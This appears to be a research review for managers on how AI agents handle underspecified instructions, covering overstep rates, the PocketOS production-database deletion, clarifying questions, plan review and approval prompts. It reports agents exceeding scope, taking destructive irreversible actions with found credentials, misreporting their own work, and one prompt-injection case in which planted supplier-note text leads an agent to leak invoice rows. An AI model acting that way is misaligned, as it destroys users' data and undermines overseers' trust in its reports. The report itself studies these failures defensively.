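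Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The runs covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Rates for individual configurations ranged from 10.5% for one using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. These models are newer and mostly much stronger than those in UnderSpecBench, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

Zhang and colleagues derived every task in their study from a case in which an agent had already overstepped. Every task also includes something that might lead the agent to overstep again, such as a message from a colleague or a note from an earlier session. The data therefore don't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. *SNARE* reports almost the same rate, 19.51%, for harmless coding requests, but its designers also created their scenarios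 to draw out this behaviour, so neither figure estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary work. However, Zhang and colleagues counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other ways in which the agents overstepped.

In the study, 19.1% of the runs in which the agent finished the task included an unauthorised action, so finishing the task does not show that the agent stayed within the request. Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). They were not significantly more careful when the unauthorised action would directly damage someone's safety or privacy, overstepping in 17.9% of those runs and 20.8% of the others. This agrees with the result for blast radius in UnderSpecBench, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

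In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents astray more often (23.5%) than malicious text planted for them to read (17.6%). A company that protects its agents only against attackers would miss the more common problem.

The simulated user could answer questions at any time, but agents consulted the user before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest, though consulting the user may not have been the reason for the difference.

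Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested the effect of silence about authority more directly. They gave agents the same harmless requests with and without a statement of what the agent was authorised to touch. Claude Code's rate of exceeding the authorised scope was zero with the statement and 17.1% without it. The rate was also higher without the statement for every other model tested both ways. Nothing else differed within each pair, so this is good evidence that omitting the statement makes agents overstep. Qu and colleagues suspect that agents given the statement match its wording instead of working out the boundary for themselves. That is a problem for test designers, but managers can still include the statement in their briefs.

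### What programmers object to

Researchers created the gaps in all of these experiments. Tang and colleagues instead studied 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories, looking for points where the programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model extracted these episodes, and a second pass discarded those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one episode can take several forms.

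| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a limit the programmer had stated | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Said an upload had succeeded when it had not |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Code that failed its tests |
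| Misdiagnosed the technical situation | 11.6% | Blamed stored temporary files for a fault in one source file |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the code when asked only to explain it |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Used the wrong file path |

Tang and colleagues attributed only 15.4% of all episodes to an ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent instruction, and 36.5% to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Among misreadings, however, gaps in the instruction accounted for 44.1% of episodes. The agent typically chose one of several plausible readings, as with the scrolling. In a further 11.1% of all episodes, the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project, which also meant settling a question without checking. These figures are rough, because the model's labels for causes matched the experts' agreed labels in only 72% of a sample,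 and the two experts had agreed with each other on 65%.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only consequences for the programmer were extra effort and lost trust. In 8.4%, the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work.

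However, the low rate of damage may depend on the programmers watching the agent. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. The outcome of the rest is unknown, since people rarely write to an agent to confirm that a fix worked. Of the visible resolutions, 91.5% came when the agent corrected itself after the programmer objected, and 3.0% when it did so unprompted. In the remaining 5.5%, the programmer took over. Mistakes may therefore do more damage when a manager sends off a brief and returns an hour later, because the manager isn't there to object.

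Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the programmer complained about it, so their data also exclude wrong guesses that nobody noticed. Programmers can spot a broken limit more easily than a misreading because they remember stating the limit. The true share of misreadings may therefore be higher than 27.0%.

### The PocketOS deletion

One of the best-known failures of this kind happened on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage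 volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request that deleted, in nine seconds, the volume holding the live customer database.

Ji and colleagues cite the case as an example of an instruction failing to enforce a scope, but the public record gives limited support for that reading. Crane quotes the agent's later explanation but not the original instruction, so outsiders can't tell whether the instruction confined the work to staging. Adding "work only in staging" might not have helped, because the agent's explanation was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. An agent that believed this would have had no reason to think it was breaking the rule. The explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion,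 since the model wrote it afterward in reply to an accusation, but it fits the other facts.

PocketOS also had written rules. The ones the agent quoted back included an order never to guess and a ban on destructive git commands without an explicit request. Git tracks versions of code, so the ban did not literally cover deleting a database. But the agent guessed, which broke the first rule.

The evidence for excess permissions is much stronger. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which to pick. He describes most of the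 narrower tokens as limiting which project or environment a program can reach, not which operations it can perform there. A token confined to staging should therefore have prevented the deletion, but one created to manage domains in the live system might still have allowed it.

Railway also carried out the request immediately. Customers had 48 hours to undo the same deletion if they made it in the web dashboard, but requests sent directly by programs had no such delay. Railway has since added one and recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 message announcing the recovery.

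The deletion therefore had at least two causes. The agent acted on an unchecked assumption and sent a request nobody had asked for, and the poorly restricted token and missing delay allowed that request to destroy live data. Clearer wording might have made the guess less likely, but the same guess would have produced only an error message if the token had been properly restricted. Anyone who uses agents can check for the same weakness by searching the folders an agent can read for stored passwords and tokens and finding out what each one permits.

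### How the agent might read the renewal request

The original renewal request, "Email our lapsed subscribers the renewal offer", has at least six defensible readings, and each leaves different signs.

| What the agent assumes | What it does | How the manager could tell |
|---|---|---|
| "Lapsed" means marked as lapsed in the customer database | Sends 4,200 emails | The count is 750 too high, and the trace shows a query on the customer database |
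| The same, but the do-not-contact list applies to every mailing | Sends 4,050 emails | The count is 600 too high, and some recipients reply that they are still subscribers |
| "Lapsed" means lapsed in billing, and the request covers all of them | Sends 3,600 emails | The count is 150 too high, and those 150 names are on the do-not-contact list |
| The billing table and the do-not-contact list both apply, and the request is permission to send | Sends 3,450 emails at once | The count is right, but the emails went out before the legal team approved the text |
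| "Email" means prepare the emails | Saves 3,450 drafts | The sent folder is empty |
| The job includes correcting the records that disagree | Prepares the drafts and changes 600 entries in the customer database | The changes appear only in the trace and the database's own log |

In UnderSpecBench's terms, the 600 people who have not lapsed are wrong targets for the email, and so are the 150 on the do-not-contact list. Changing the database is excess scope, even if every correction is accurate. The manager may not find out about the database changes for months, because the request was about emails and the emails look fine.

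Sending 3,450 emails without approval is the hardest error to catch from the result, because the agent chose the right people and the total is what the manager expected. Someone would find the error only by comparing the time of sending with the date of the legal team's approval, and a manager who has just seen the right number has little reason to check.

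## Deciding when the agent should ask, state an assumption or stop

One question to the manager would have prevented several of the mistakes in the renewal job. But an agent can't ask about everything, because a single message typically sets off around ten actions, and many of them involve a choice. It needs a way to tell which choices are worth asking a person about.

### The cost of a guess and the cost of a question

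A simple rule is that the agent should ask when the chance that its guess is wrong, times the cost of being wrong, exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose the agent notices that the customer database lists 600 more lapsed subscribers than the billing table. It would use the database, but estimates a 30% chance that the database is wrong. Each offer that reaches someone who hasn't lapsed costs the company $2, mostly in discounts for people who were already paying. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.30 × 600 × $2 = $360. If a question costs $20 in delay and the manager's time, the agent should ask.

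The 30% estimate doesn't have to be accurate. A mistake would cost $1,200, so the $20 question is worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1.7%. If the tables differed by only eight people, a mistake would cost $16, which is less than the question, so the agent should pick a table and continue.

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the full calculation into an agent in *Value of Information*. The agent lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and works out how well its best action would do on average. For each question it could ask, it then considers the possible answers and works out how well it could do after each one. The average improvement is the value of the question. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking and picks the question with the highest remaining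 value. It acts once no question's value exceeds the penalty.

Unlike the simple rule, this calculation compares asking with the guess that has the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most likely one. Suppose the company loses 50 cents in renewals for each lapsed subscriber the agent leaves out. If the agent uses the billing table, there is a 70% chance that it wrongly leaves out 600 people, so the expected loss is 0.70 × 600 × $0.50 = $210. Billing is then the safer guess, even though the agent considers it less likely to be right, and the question is worth $210 instead of $360, which is still well above the $20 cost of asking.

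Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, such as asking until the model reports 90% confidence, in 18 of 20 conditions. It also kept asking for longer when a correct answer was worth more. But it did worse when each question carried a large penalty. At the highest penalty in one series of tests, an agent using the method scored −0.96 and an agent that asked nothing scored 0, so the method was still choosing questions that lowered the score by more than their answers raised it.

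### Gaps that never enter the calculation

The rule covers only gaps that the agent notices. Nothing in the manager's sentence or the two tables suggests that the company has a do-not-contact list, so the agent puts the chance of a mistake there at zero. Because the agent multiplies that chance by the cost of the mistake, it would calculate that a question was worth nothing even if each of the 150 forbidden emails led to a $500 fine and the company lost $75,000. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the possible questions in advance, so their agent never had to think of one itself.

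Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, the experiment with damaged briefs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how answers would have changed the results. For every run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average for the same task, model and harness with a full brief.

| Brief | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated gain in success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
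| Goal missing | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

On average, the agents' own questions could have raised success by about 15 points when goals were missing, 8 when context was missing and only 3 when constraints were missing. The gain for constraints is small because the agents asked in so few of the runs that lacked them. Answers would still have been useful, since a full brief would have turned an estimated 65% of the runs in which they did ask into successes. An agent that lacks a constraint can finish the job without difficulty, while one with no goal soon gets stuck and has to do something about it.

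Even 3 points is probably too high, because the estimate assumes that any question gets the agent all the information missing from the brief. An agent that asked about a file format, for example, would also learn the access rules.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, but its constraints are mostly of a different kind. The experiment removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and let agents question a simulated user. On one of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, questions recovered between 29 and 45 points of success when the missing detail was a constraint. In LHAW, constraints are mostly parameters that an agent can see it needs to do the work, such as whether "top customers" means top by revenue or by number of orders. AM-Bench removed limits on access, which an agent can break without noticing that they exist.

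Better questions therefore can't replace a standing list of topics to ask about, which works even when the agent suspects nothing.

### The harness also affects how often agents ask

In AM-Bench, the average rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. Nearly all of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of runs with damaged briefs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Without NullClaw, the rate varied more between models than between harnesses.

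A harness's instructions could plausibly encourage or discourage questions, but Huang and colleagues did not isolate what NullClaw does differently. NullClaw's effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek-v4-pro asked questions in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%).

A company that switches harnesses may therefore get an agent that asks far more or far less, even if it keeps the same model. The company can easily test this by taking the brief for an old job, removing one fact that the agent can't look up, and seeing whether the agent asks for it.

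### What makes a question worth asking

An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller has to arrive would help the agent choose, whereas asking which airline they prefer would reveal something about the traveller without helping with the choice.

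CLEAT is a training method that measures this difference. The agent starts from the same point in a conversation with a simulated user and completes the task several times after asking a particular question and several times without being made to ask it. The difference in average score is the value of the question. A small controller learns to predict that value, and the same runs are used to train the agent to use the answers. CLEAT repeats the measurement during training because a question is worth little if the agent can't use the answer.

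With a small model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. In a travel test it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. Some of its other leads were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers also tried guiding the training by how much an answer revealed about the user. In two of six settings this gave worse results than no guidance, as one would expect from the flight example.

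The user also has to be able to answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied questions about 500 software problem reports from which they had removed information. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for a precise value such as a version number, the result of a simple action, or something the person could see or share, such as an error message. A typical unanswerable question was "What is the middleware execution order?", which few people reporting a fault would know. Similarly, the manager can easily answer "Is the billing table or the customer database right?" but may not know how the database decides that someone has lapsed.

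Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions before a separate programming agent starts work. The training rewarded questions that were answerable and relevant to success, and penalised questions that were generic or already answered in the report. They then compared CLARITI with larger models on 250 incomplete reports.

| Source of the questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
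|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| No questions, but the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved about as many tasks as GPT-5 (only three more) but asked 41% fewer questions. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. They suggest that unanswerable questions fill the agent's context with text it can't use. CLARITI could still improve a lot, since a model acting as judge rated only about 37% of its questions as answerable.

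### Asking everything at once

An agent interrupts a manager less by asking three questions in one message than by sending them an hour apart. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made 750 programming problems incomplete or vague and counted the conversation turns that 11 coding agents needed to fill the gaps. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing technical details, taking an average of 1.5 turns per detail. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% and averaged 2.4 turns per detail. It tended to ask about one detail and wait for the reply before identifying another it needed.

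A low average number of turns can be misleading because it covers only the details that the agent recovered. Aider with GPT-5 averaged 1.6 turns but missed about 60% of the details. Someone who judges agents by how rarely they interrupt might prefer it to Claude Opus 4.1, which averaged 1.9 turns and recovered 93.0% of the details.

Vague words caused more trouble than missing information. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the problems after clarification, but only about 10% when it had to guess at a missing goal or technical detail, and 6.7% when a vague term replaced a precise one. Pu and colleagues similarly noticed that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas a complete omission sometimes prompted a question. "Lapsed" is also vague but looks like a definition, so the agent may not realise that it needs a more precise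 definition.

### How much asking is too much

Models differ widely in how readily they ask. In LHAW's MCP-Atlas tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions overall, but both models' success rates rose by 32 points, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On programming tasks, however, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

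A sentence about the user can change how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user's availability and counted its questions over 300 runs. With no description, it asked 186 questions, which raised its average score for partial progress by 23.3 points. When the prompt described a user who was present and waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6 points. When the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 and gained 16.7 points. Compared with giving no description, the 80 extra questions increased the gain by only 2.3 points, while asking 62 fewer reduced it by 6.6.

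Managers can use this by telling the agent how available they are, but they should choose carefully which interruptions to allow. "Interrupt me only to prevent a factual failure" gives an agent no reason to ask about permission. "Interrupt me if you are unsure whether you may do something, or before anything you can't undo" limits questions without discouraging the important ones.

### What simulated users leave out

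The tests of LHAW, CLARITI, CLEAT and ClarEval used a program or a language model to simulate the user. In LHAW and CLARITI, the simulated user could consult the original task, and in ClarEval it followed a script that people had checked. These simulated users reply at once, know the correct answer and never lose patience. A real manager may be in a meeting, may not know which table is right, or may give a vague answer such as "the usual one".

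The experiments therefore show how well agents use good answers, but not whether people would give such answers. Answering CLARITI's 3.0 questions may also be no less work than answering GPT-5's 5.1, because a single question can ask for several things and take far longer to answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues say they have yet to establish whether CLEAT works with real users, whose goals may change during the work.

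Simulated users can also make questions look less useful than they are. Pu and colleagues told their simulated users to answer only questions about the information the researchers had removed. A human coworker who is asked "Which list should I use?" might reply "Billing, and don't send anything yet, legal still has the text," which would give the agent information it didn't know it was missing.

### What developers want their models to do

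Anthropic has published norms for this choice in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to help train its Claude models. It wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to unstated standards. In the renewal job, an agent would be reading its instructions too literally if it emailed someone who renewed this morning just because the table still lists them as lapsed, and too liberally if it corrected the customer database. Respecting the do-not-contact list is an unstated standard.

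Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as making choices that are clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It also wants Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

OpenAI gives similar guidance in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An earlier version of the Model Spec also included a guideline to state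 assumptions, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

Both companies make the decision depend on what the action could do, as the calculation does. Their models may not behave this way, though, and Anthropic warns in the preface to its constitution that Claude may not always live up to it. The agents in UnderSpecBench, most of which used Anthropic or OpenAI models, were hardly more cautious when more was at stake. A manager who wants an agent to be careful with a particular action should name that action in the brief.

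### The case against frequent questions

A question interrupts the user and delays the work, and asking too often makes the agent seem less capable. Pu and colleagues list these three drawbacks but did not measure them. They are decisive for many users, because someone who delegates a job to free up an afternoon gains little if the agent writes every ten minutes. Extra questions may not help either. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share of answerable questions fell.

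This is a good argument against asking about every gap, but it doesn't justify guessing silently. The agent can often go ahead and state its assumption, which takes the manager a few seconds to read. Suppose it only drafts the renewal emails, and redoing them with another list would cost $5. With a 30% chance of using the wrong list, the expected loss is $1.50, far less than the $20 it costs to ask. The agent should draft now and write, "I took the lapsed subscribers from the customer database, which has 600 more than the billing table." The calculation changes when the agent is about to send the emails, because it can't unsend them. The right choice can therefore differ between steps of the same job.

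A stated assumption prevents harm only if someone reads it in time. A manager who first learns about the customer database from a report on 4,200 sent emails can no longer prevent the damage. The statement also has to be specific, because "I made some reasonable assumptions about the recipients" gives the manager nothing to correct.

The agent can also reduce the delay from asking by putting its questions in one message and continuing with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answers. The manager can then reply after the meeting without holding up the whole job.

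### When the agent should stop

A blocker is an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it, such as the missing legal approval. The agent should not apply the calculation to a blocker. The company requires approval so that lawyers judge the text, rather than whoever is keen to finish the mailing. Even if the agent estimates a 95% chance of approval and a smaller expected loss from sending the emails than from waiting, it should stop before sending them. It should say what it is waiting for and who can provide it, and continue only with work that the condition allows.

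If the agent asks whether it may send a message and nobody replies, it has no new information and should not treat the silence as permission. It can continue reversible work using its best guess, but it should wait for a reply before taking an irreversible step.

The table below combines these rules. An action counts as easy to undo only if the agent has checked that it is. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database assumed without checking that the deletion would affect only the test system.

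| Situation | The next action is easy to undo | The next action is hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable record settles the matter | Follow the record and continue | Follow the record, continue, and name it in the report |
| Several readings are possible, and a wrong guess would probably cost less than a question | Continue and state the assumption | Continue only if the brief clearly authorises the action, and state the assumption |
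| Several readings are possible, and a wrong guess would probably cost more than a question | Ask, and work on other parts in the meantime | Ask, and don't act until the answer arrives |
| The agent has asked about a choice within its authority, and nobody has replied | Continue with the safest reading and mark the result as provisional | Stop before the action and say what is missing |
| The action needs a permission or approval that nobody has given | Don't take it, but prepare whatever the brief allows | Stop, and name the person who can give permission |
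| Nothing seems to be missing | Continue | First go through the standing list of topics, such as approvals, exclusions and sources |

In the renewal job, the agent could draft emails to the 3,600 people on both lists and then send the manager one message: "The customer database has 600 more lapsed subscribers than billing. Which is right? Has legal approved the text? Is there anyone we must not contact?" The first question comes from a mismatch the agent noticed, and the other two from the standing list. The manager can answer all three in a minute, before any customer has received an email.

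## Reviewing the plan and approving actions before they happen

Questions depend on the agent deciding to ask them. Two other checks show the manager what the agent is about to do, whether or not it has doubts. The manager can review the agent's plan before it starts, and an approval prompt holds back a particular action, such as sending an email, until the manager agrees to it.

### How the two checks work

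*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research system from Microsoft that has both checks. When the user types a task, the lead agent asks a question if the task is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps on the screen or type a message asking the agent to revise them. The agent starts work only after the user presses "Accept Plan", and it must get the user's approval again if it later needs a different plan.

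The approval prompts work separately. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user every time. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the system does it without asking. Clicking a button may be irreversible, because it could open a menu or place an order, so a language model checks each proposed click to determine whether the user must approve it.

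Claude Code has a similar planning mode. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page, the agent can read files and run exploratory commands in this mode, but in most sessions it can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. The user can change the plan in a text editor before approving it. When approving, the user chooses whether the agent asks before each edit or continues in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews its actions in place of the user. A user who picks auto mode approves the plan and gives up most later prompts with the same keystroke.

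### What people catch in a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's plans. The study gave 248 participants six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three of the agent's initial plans were good and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some neither.

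| What participants could change | Plan quality (out of 5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| The actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| The plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| The plan and the actions | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in correct results were not significant, but editing made the plans slightly worse on average. It clearly helped with one plan, for a currency exchange task. That plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan, compared with 10% to 13% of participants who could edit it. Editing did harm when the plan was already good. In an alarm-setting task, it lowered correct results from 95% to 75% among participants who couldn't change the actions.

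People also trusted the flawed plans. The plan for booking a television repair had faults, but no more than 10% of the participants who couldn't edit it said they distrusted it. Those who could edit it were no better at judging it. He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

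The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so current plans would probably contain fewer faults of this kind. A more important limit is that the participants worked on somebody else's tasks and knew only what was in the instructions. The manager in the renewal job knows which table is right, and a plan review is supposed to bring out that kind of knowledge. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI and found that they often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Three were disappointed that the agent didn't adopt their changes.

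Mozannar and colleagues also ran Magentic-UI with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. The share of tasks solved rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the simulated user could both comment on the plan and help during the work, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the result doesn't show how much the plan review contributed.

A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. In the study by He and colleagues, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. In a trip-planning task, the plan was correct but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants couldn't intervene in the agent's actions, 3% to 6% of them got a correct result, compared with 22% to 23% when they could.

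### Why a plan can look right and hide an assumption

An agent might propose this plan for the renewal job: "1. Get the list of lapsed subscribers. 2. Write the renewal email. 3. Send it to everyone on the list." The manager would very likely accept it, because it restates the original request in more words. The manager takes "lapsed subscribers" to mean the people in the billing table, while the agent means the people in the customer database. Because the plan doesn't name the source of the list, the manager sees no reason to object.

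A plan also presents the option the agent chose without the alternatives. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Nikos, who is building software to manage papers submitted to a conference. The agent's plan says that authors shouldn't learn who reviewed their papers, "to ensure a blind review process". That sounds fine, so Nikos accepts it. He doesn't notice that reviewers will still see the authors' names, or that he had a choice between single-blind and double-blind review.

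Aporia, the tool that Kasibatla and colleagues built, reads the code and asks the programmer about such choices one at a time, using yes-or-no questions such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The tool saves the answers in a list called the Decision Bank, which the programmer can edit at any time. It also writes tests to check that the finished code follows each decision.

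Fourteen programmers each spent 25 minutes working on one feature with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code and its ordinary plans. Both tools ran on the same model. The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules their software followed, such as who could see which parts of a paper. The code contradicted 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia and 12.1% after using Claude Code. After adjusting for the task and the order in which people used the tools, the researchers estimate that Aporia made such a mismatch 79% less likely.

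This is good evidence that questions about individual decisions help people know what they have agreed to. The study did not measure whether people made better decisions. It was also small, and Kasibatla and colleagues deliberately used tasks with many open choices, so they don't recommend the method for small, well-defined jobs. Answering the questions can also become routine. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Another realised only while filling in the questionnaire that they had approved Claude Code's plan too quickly.

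The manager can get some of the same benefit without special software by asking the agent to plan this way: "For each step, name the source you will use, how many people it affects, and the main alternative you decided against." The first step then becomes "Take the 4,200 people marked as lapsed in the customer database, not the 3,600 in billing." The agent has to look at both tables to write that step, so it should do its reading before it plans. Nobody has tested this wording, and it can't reveal an alternative the agent doesn't know about, such as waiting for the legal team.

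### What people catch in approval prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although rejecting a plan is also the usual way to request a change.

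Anthropic commissioned a more informative test. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts. The participants also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Even so, approval prompts are a weak check if people miss more than four out of five obvious dangers.

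Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

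Approval prompts also fail because they leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and file systems, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run.

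People can also set rules in advance, when they have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. Its 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

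The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, so asking them first did not prevent those actions. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show what caused the gap.

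### When each step looks harmless

Some harmful actions look innocent even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the full invoice rows into report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains what they wanted to keep private.

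The renewal job can go wrong in the same way without an attacker. If the agent builds the wrong recipient list from the customer database in step two, and asks in step nine for approval to send the offer to "the recipient list", the mistake was made seven steps before the approval prompt.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests, assigning 20 unpaid volunteers to each interface. Each of the 80 participants decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the outcome. It showed the original instruction, the exact action,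 and the combined result of the action and the earlier steps in one place, with links to the supporting log entries. In the auditor's case, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The participant had to judge whether that was allowed.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
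|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by outcome | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

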